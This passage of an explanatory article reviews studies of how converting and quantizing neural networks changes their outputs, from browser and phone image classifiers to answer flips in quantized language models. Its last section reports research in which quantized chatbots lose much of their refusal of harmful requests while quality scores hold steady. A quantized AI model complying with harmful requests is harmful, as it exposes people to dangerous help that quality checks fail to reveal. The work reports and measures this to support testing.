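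The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In the CNTK example, differences of at most about 0.0000004 after the first layer grew roughly ten-millionfold, to a difference of 3.84 in the logit for "airplane". Changing a pixel by one of its 256 brightness levels disturbs the network some ten thousand times more than those rounding errors do. A network that magnified every tiny disturbance so strongly would give erratic labels to photographs that look identical, and could hardly classify 83% of new ones correctly. Networks can be very sensitive to a few carefully chosen disturbances, which is how the attacks above work, but rounding errors are not chosen in this way.

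CNTK is the only framework for which the study reports a clear loss, although PyTorch and MXNet also do arithmetic in their own way and ResNet-20 is just as deep in them. In the preprint, the group had trained networks in Theano and converted them to TensorFlow and Torch, again with MMdnn. All the converted models, including ResNet-20, gave the same labels on the test data.

A fault in the converter or in one of CNTK's operations is therefore more likely than rounding alone. The group warned in a footnote to the preprint that the converter, MMdnn, often failed to preserve a model's structure when converting from Keras to PyTorch, and might not preserve every weight exactly. The fault may also involve the shortcuts, which set ResNet-20 apart from the other networks. But Guo and colleagues did not isolate a cause, and the CNTK failure remains unexplained, much like the disagreements DiffChaser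 found after Core ML conversion alone.

A simple experiment could have settled it by giving each CNTK layer the exact input that the corresponding TensorFlow layer received, so that errors could not accumulate. If every layer's output then agreed to seven digits, the difference would come from small errors accumulating through the layers. A layer whose output disagreed would contain the faulty operation.

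### The preprint in which ResNet-20 survived

A year before the conference paper, the same group had found no loss of accuracy in browsers. In their preprint of November 2018, ResNet-20 scored 83.05% both on the PC and in Chrome. The other three image networks also kept their accuracy, and the group concluded that "current converters will not lose accuracy without quantization". The conference paper reuses many of the preprint's phone measurements, but its browser results come from newly trained networks and new runs.

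Chrome took 201 seconds to run ResNet-20's test set in the preprint and 23 in the conference paper, so something about the browser set-up had clearly changed in between. The preprint gives the browser version, Chrome 70, but not the TensorFlow.js version. The later study used TensorFlow.js 0.14.2.

One possible cause is the way TensorFlow.js packed numbers into the graphics processor's memory, which it had recently begun to do more tightly to gain speed. TensorFlow.js' *Releases* dates the notes for version 0.14 to 11 December, a few weeks after the preprint. According to those notes, the developers changed when the software packs and unpacks numbers and how it rearranges them when an array changes shape. A mistake in these steps could scramble a 1×1 convolution and leave larger ones intact. Another possibility is that the preprint's runs never used WebGL. A developer at the technology company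 Bakken & Baeck had an image-generating network that worked in Chrome but produced a mess in Safari, where TensorFlow.js had silently switched from WebGL to its slower code for the main processor. No document connects either possibility to the bug, so the reason for the different results is unknown.

The repair is just as poorly documented. TensorFlow.js 1.0 came out on 6 March 2019, when the promised fix was due, but its release notes list no correction to 1×1 convolutions. The detailed notes for 0.15, the last series before it, don't list one either. A developer who had put ResNet-20 on a web page that winter could not have learned from these notes that the software had probably made a twentieth of the model's answers wrong.

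The preprint's finding was presumably correct for the software the group had installed, but a later set-up produced a different result for the same kind of network. A clean test result for a converted model therefore applies only to the combination of converter, software version and hardware tested, and the developer has to repeat the test after an update.

### Later faults of the same kind

Of the four frameworks in the study, TensorFlow and PyTorch are still maintained, while Microsoft and Apache have ended development of CNTK and MXNet. TensorFlow.js has slowed down, and releasealert.dev's *tensorflow/tfjs* page lists its last release as 14 January 2025.

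Convolution errors continued to appear in TensorFlow.js long after 2019. The notes for version 3.17 list a fix for convolutions that WebGL computes by matrix multiplication. According to TensorFlow.js, the fix affects multiple batches in one data layout. Two versions later, a user reported in *Mismatch in packed depthwise conv 2d results on Mali GPU* that another kind of convolution gave incorrect results on a Pixel 6 Pro. The fault appeared on every Android device the user tried that had a Mali graphics processor. One layer's weights filled a strip of graphics memory 3,672 units long, and the results were correct after the user set the maximum length below that. The user guessed that the software was reading the wrong places in the strip.

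Newer browser software has had similar trouble. ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running networks saved in the exchange format ONNX, can use WebGPU, the successor to WebGL. *Fix WebGPU ConvTranspose shader bugs for non-vectorizable input channels*, a note by onnxruntime's developers, describes two mistakes in an operation that typically enlarges images. The code looked up weights at positions meant for the input data. It also handled channels in groups of four and did not multiply any leftover channels by the weights.

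We can't estimate how often converted networks go wrong from these individual bug reports, but they show why a fault can escape testing for so long. The ONNX Runtime mistakes affected layers with, for example, five or seven input channels per group. A developer who tested only networks with 16, 32 or 64 channels per group would have seen correct results.

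## Quantized networks on phones: steady test accuracy, changed answers

The browser bug showed up on the standard test images. On phones, Guo and colleagues saw almost no change in accuracy on those images, even after reducing the weights from 32 bits to 8.

They ran the four image networks through TensorFlow Lite on three Android phones (a Nexus 6, a Nexus 6P and a Huawei Mate 20X) and through Core ML on an iPhone 6S, an iPhone 8 and an iPad Pro. Each device ran every network twice, once converted without quantization and once quantized to 8 bits, except that the team could only quantize VGG-16 to 16 bits on the Apple devices. Quantization shrank the files by roughly half to three-quarters; on Android, for example, VGG-16 went from 129 megabytes to 33.

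These are the accuracies on the Nexus 6 and Nexus 6P, in percent. The starting values differ slightly from those in the browser tests, and the paper doesn't explain why.

| Network | Test images, converted only | Test images, 8-bit | Generated images, converted only | Generated images, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 98.70 | 98.69 | 87.42 | 82.32 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.13 | 99.13 | 89.24 | 83.31 |
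| ResNet-20 | 83.05 | 83.06 | 77.70 | 73.49 |
| VGG-16 | 84.20 | 84.19 | 79.25 | 75.28 |

On the original test images, accuracy changed by at most 0.12 points across the six devices, for ResNet-20 on the Mate 20X, and a few quantized variants scored slightly higher than before. On generated data, the 8-bit variants lost about four to seven points, and LeNet-5 on the iPad Pro lost the most.

Quantization made every network faster on the Android phones. The Mate 20X took 323 seconds instead of 1,596 to run VGG-16 through the test set. Every network became slower on the Apple devices, by at most 6%. Guo and colleagues found the slowdown confusing and reported it to the Core ML developers, but give no cause. Core ML probably stored the weights as 8-bit integers and converted them back to floating-point numbers before calculating, which saves space but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

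### Core ML again

Conversion alone had no effect on the Android phones, even on the generated images. On the Apple devices, it lowered accuracy on those images by up to 1.7 points. ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 77.70% on the server to 76.28% on the iPhone 6S and 76.26% on the iPad Pro, but only to 77.03% on the iPhone 8. All three devices ran the same version of iOS, so the hardware, or the way Core ML used it, must have affected the answers.

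DiffChaser also found many disagreements after Core ML conversion and few after TensorFlow Lite conversion. That experiment ran Core ML on a MacBook, so the laptop could have been the cause, but the phone results make that less likely. Neither paper tested this, but both sets of results would make sense if Core ML did its arithmetic at 16 bits even for models it stored at 32. Storing the weights at 16 bits would then change little, which fits the VGG-16 result, where accuracy on generated images barely changed when the team cut the model's weights to 16 bits on the Apple devices.

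Guo and colleagues also varied the number of bits for ResNet-20 on the iPad Pro. Their text gives accuracies on generated data of 77.57% at 16 bits, 74.42% at 8 and 8.53% at 4. These figures don't match the paper's table, which lists 72.13% at 8 bits and only 76.26% without quantization. The 77.57% matches the table's entry for VGG-16 on that device, so someone may have mixed up the networks. The large drop at 4 bits is probably real, since 8.53% is worse than guessing among ten classes, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

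### Images made to expose differences

Guo and colleagues generated the images by combining TensorFuzz and DeepHunter, not with DiffChaser. They altered digits and photographs to bring out differences between the model on the PC and its copy on the phone, making 25,000 images for each LeNet and 28,000 for each of the other two networks.

The drop in accuracy therefore shows that there are many images on which quantization does harm, but not how often a user would encounter one, because the tools searched for such images and Guo and colleagues don't report how many others the tools tried and discarded. They ran a statistical test and found the drop significant, but that only rules out chance within the generated set. It doesn't make the set representative, so the compiler developers' complaint that "Nobody would do that" applies fully here.

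*Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, a 2022 study by Qiang Hu, Xiaofei Xie and others, used images that had not been chosen because they caused problems, which a fair answer requires. Hu and Xie had both worked on the 2019 phone study, but Lei Ma was not involved in the 2022 study.

### Fog, noise and unfamiliar cameras

Hu and colleagues quantized eight networks to 8 and 16 bits with TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, though TensorFlow Lite could not quantize the two text networks to 8 bits. They compared each quantized network with its original on the ordinary test data and on data that differed from the training data. For the latter, they used public collections of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs corrupted with fog, blur, noise and similar effects. For wildlife photographs, they used pictures from other camera traps, and for film reviews,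 texts from other websites and customers.

Three of the networks also appear in the phone study. For 8-bit TensorFlow Lite variants, the two studies compare as follows:

| Network | Accuracy lost on generated images, 2019 (points) | Average accuracy change on ordinary and corrupted images, 2022 (points, up or down) | Average labels changed per 10,000 images, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 5.10 | 0.23 | 103 |
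| LeNet-5 | 5.93 | 0.09 | 69 |
| ResNet-20 | 4.21 | 0.20 | 295 |

The comparison is rough because the networks were trained separately, but the accuracy figures differ by a factor of twenty or more, so most of the loss in the 2019 study must come from how the tools chose the images. Quantizing LeNet-1 still changed 14 labels out of 10,000 on ordinary digits and 542 on digits in fog. The network's accuracy in fog rose by 0.78 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a small improvement.

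In 241 of 294 comparisons, Hu and colleagues counted more disagreements on the shifted data than on the ordinary test data. The trend is convincing for digits, but two problems weaken the overall count. First, the wildlife counts come from test sets of different sizes. One variant changed 14,279 labels on the photographs from other cameras, but the whole ordinary test set has only 8,154 photographs. Second, the two CIFAR-10 networks at 8 bits in TensorFlow Lite had fewer disagreements on 33 of 38 corrupted sets than on the ordinary photographs, which is the opposite of the overall trend. One of these networks had between 51 and 164 disagreements on each of the first fifteen corruptions in alphabetical order and between 604 and 883 on each of the last four, so something in the set-up may have changed partway through.

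The wildlife photographs give the clearest evidence that ordinary data can reveal changed answers without a search tool. Quantizing DenseNet-121 to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite changed 2,830 of its 8,154 predicted labels on the ordinary test set and cut accuracy from 76% to 57%. On the same photographs, the same quantization changed 326 of ResNet-50's labels (4%) but left its accuracy exactly the same. A 16-bit Core ML variant of DenseNet-121 also kept its accuracy on the photographs from other cameras, although 216 labels changed.

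The next table shows how this can happen. It assumes 1,000 photographs and uses ResNet-50's figures of 76% accuracy and 4% changed labels. The split of the 40 changed labels into three kinds is hypothetical.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong, same label as before | Variant wrong, new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 746 | – | 14 |
| Original wrong | 14 | 214 | 12 |

Both models label 760 photographs correctly. Quantization corrects 14 answers and makes 14 others wrong, so the total stays the same. Another 12 photographs change from one wrong label to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

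### Confident disagreements and attempts at repair

DiffChaser's premise is that disagreements lie close to the decision boundary. Hu and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to tell disagreements from other inputs, each using one of four measures of the original model's uncertainty. The margin, here the gap between the two highest probabilities, did best in 27 of 30 cases. It did worst on DenseNet-121, the network that quantization damaged most.

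Some disagreements occurred on inputs far from the original model's decision boundary. In 226 cases on CIFAR-10 and 12 on the other datasets, that model's top two probabilities were more than 0.95 apart. All of these cases came from 8-bit TensorFlow Lite variants. Hu and colleagues suggest that this quantization moves the boundary a long way in some areas. A fault in the converter, or a quantization scale stretched by a few very large weights, could cause such a shift.

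Quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training, usually made the variants more stable. The average change in accuracy was no larger than with standard training in 10 of 12 comparisons. For ResNet-20, the change fell from 0.89 points to 0.05 with 8-bit Core ML weights, but rose from 0.20 points to 0.77 with 8-bit TensorFlow Lite weights.

Hu and colleagues also tried adding the disagreements to the training data, training the original model for a few more rounds and quantizing it again. For ResNet-50, this removed 445 of 469 disagreements but created 438 new ones, probably because further training moved the decision boundary close to other images. This is especially discouraging because the added images came from the same test set the team then used to count disagreements. The DFLARE team's add-on network avoids this side effect by correcting a compressed model's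 labels without changing its weights.

### Flips in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, much like a classifier with thousands of classes, and rounding can likewise change which token scores highest.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure that most later work on language models uses, the share of answers that "flip" from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with quantized copies on seven sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. Accuracy stayed within two points of the 16-bit original under all six quantization schemes, but under five of them a substantial share of answers flipped, up to 13.6%. The exception kept its weights at 8 bits and its activations at 16.

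A flip is narrower than a disagreement because it excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. In the table above, 28 of the 40 changed labels are flips. Including wrong-to-wrong changes would have raised the totals of Dutta and colleagues by 19% on one set of questions and 43% on another. Hu and colleagues reported flips in compressed image classifiers in 2022. Dutta and colleagues, who believed they were the first to identify the phenomenon in compressed models, contributed the name and the evidence for language models in their 2024 paper.

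Losses and gains nearly balance, even though a right answer can change to any of several wrong options, while a wrong answer must change to the single correct one to count as a gain. Dutta and colleagues explain this by margins, the gaps in probability between a model's top two options. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it answered correctly and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers therefore change more easily, and one 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones.

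Suppose the model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Quantization then makes 30 right answers wrong and changes about 53 wrong ones. If a third to a half of those 53 become correct, the model gains 18 to 26 right answers. Accuracy falls by about a point at most, although 83 answers have changed. The gains and losses nearly cancel only because these rates happen to balance, and they no longer do so when quantization is severe.

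Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the test closely matches the intended use. Most people, however, use a chatbot to write text, where an early change affects everything after it. With two of the schemes, 12–30% of answers flipped on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, compared with 2–4% on easier trivia questions. Copies with many flips also scored lower when GPT-4 graded their replies in conversations, though that test had only 80 questions.

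Developers often publish a different measure, the KL divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) tested whether KL divergence predicts how many tokens will change, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of language models. It found that the same KL divergence goes with fewer changed tokens on GSM8K than on ordinary prose, because a few tokens account for most of the divergence on GSM8K. Total variation, the amount of probability that shifts from some tokens to others, predicts the number of changed tokens better.

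Even mild quantization changes more answers in small models than in large ones. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, put 8,398 multiple-choice questions to two small Qwen3 models and simulated the rounding in memory. Going from 8 bits to 6 left the smaller model's accuracy at just under 50% but changed 15.8% of its answers. The larger model's accuracy stayed at about 68%, and 9.8% of its answers changed.

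Khan and T hoped to use such changes as a warning that an answer is wrong. The warning was hardly better than the model's own uncertainty, which fits the idea that answers change mainly where the model was already unsure. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as rounding them. A changed answer is therefore of little use to a developer as a sign of error, but the total number of changed answers can still measure how far the copy has drifted from the original.

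### Reliability with typing errors

Ordinary text corruption doesn't seem to make 4-bit language models unreliable. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights and six quantization methods. They altered trivia questions in 15 ways, such as typing errors, slang, emoji and repeated words. The 4-bit copies of the 8-billion-weight model were about as accurate as the original on the altered questions. With several methods, the copy's uncertainty was a better guide to which answers were wrong than the original's.

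Ayadi and colleagues conclude that 4 bits offer the best trade-off between reliability and size. Their main comparison holds the total number of bits fixed, so it favours a large 4-bit model over a smaller one at 16 bits. This helps someone choose a model to fit a given amount of memory. But the results don't include a count of changed answers, which developers need if they want the quantized copy of a model they have already tested to behave the same way. At 2 bits, the models' probabilities moved far from the originals' and their answers were consistently poor.

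### Preserved quality and lost refusals

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a quantized copy can lose some of that training without becoming noticeably worse at other tasks. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, measured text quality and refusals in 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Nine combinations had what Kadadekar calls a hidden danger, in which refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points while text quality fell by no more than two, if at all.

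In the most extreme case, the refusal rate of a 1-billion-weight Llama model dropped by 68 points after 4-bit quantization with the GPTQ method. But its quality score, which measures how closely its text resembles reference answers, rose by more than eight points, so a developer who checked for large changes in either direction would have noticed something. The score rose by more than two points in four of the nine cases, including every case where refusals fell by more than 50 points. The other five cases are better evidence for Kadadekar's claim, because refusals fell by 12 to 23 points while quality scores stayed within two points in either direction.

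The number of bits doesn't explain the pattern. Seven of the eleven copies made with GPTQ or AWQ, another 4-bit method, had a hidden danger, but none of the 22 copies at roughly 4 to 8 bits in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, did. Other language models judged whether each reply was a refusal. A second judge relabelled 11,470 replies without changing any of the nine results, but Kadadekar didn't have people check the labels and tested no large models.

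*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar gap between accuracy and behavior in medicine. When quantized to 4 bits, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model lost only 1.7% on medical exam questions, the smallest loss of any model compared, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%, the largest drop.

A third study, *Quantize with Confidence?* (Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo, 2026), applied six 4-bit quantization methods to two 7-billion-weight models that write computer programs. The programs mostly still worked, and their security stayed stable. The study measured security by scanning the finished code for weaknesses, which would not show whether a model had become more willing to help with a harmful request.

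Kadadekar also looked for a measurement inside the models that could replace direct tests of refusal. One candidate was the change in a model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply, which should matter if refusals fail because their margins are small. Neither this nor three other internal measurements separated the dangerous copies from the others. For now, a developer has to test the quantized copy itself with harmful requests and count how many it refuses.
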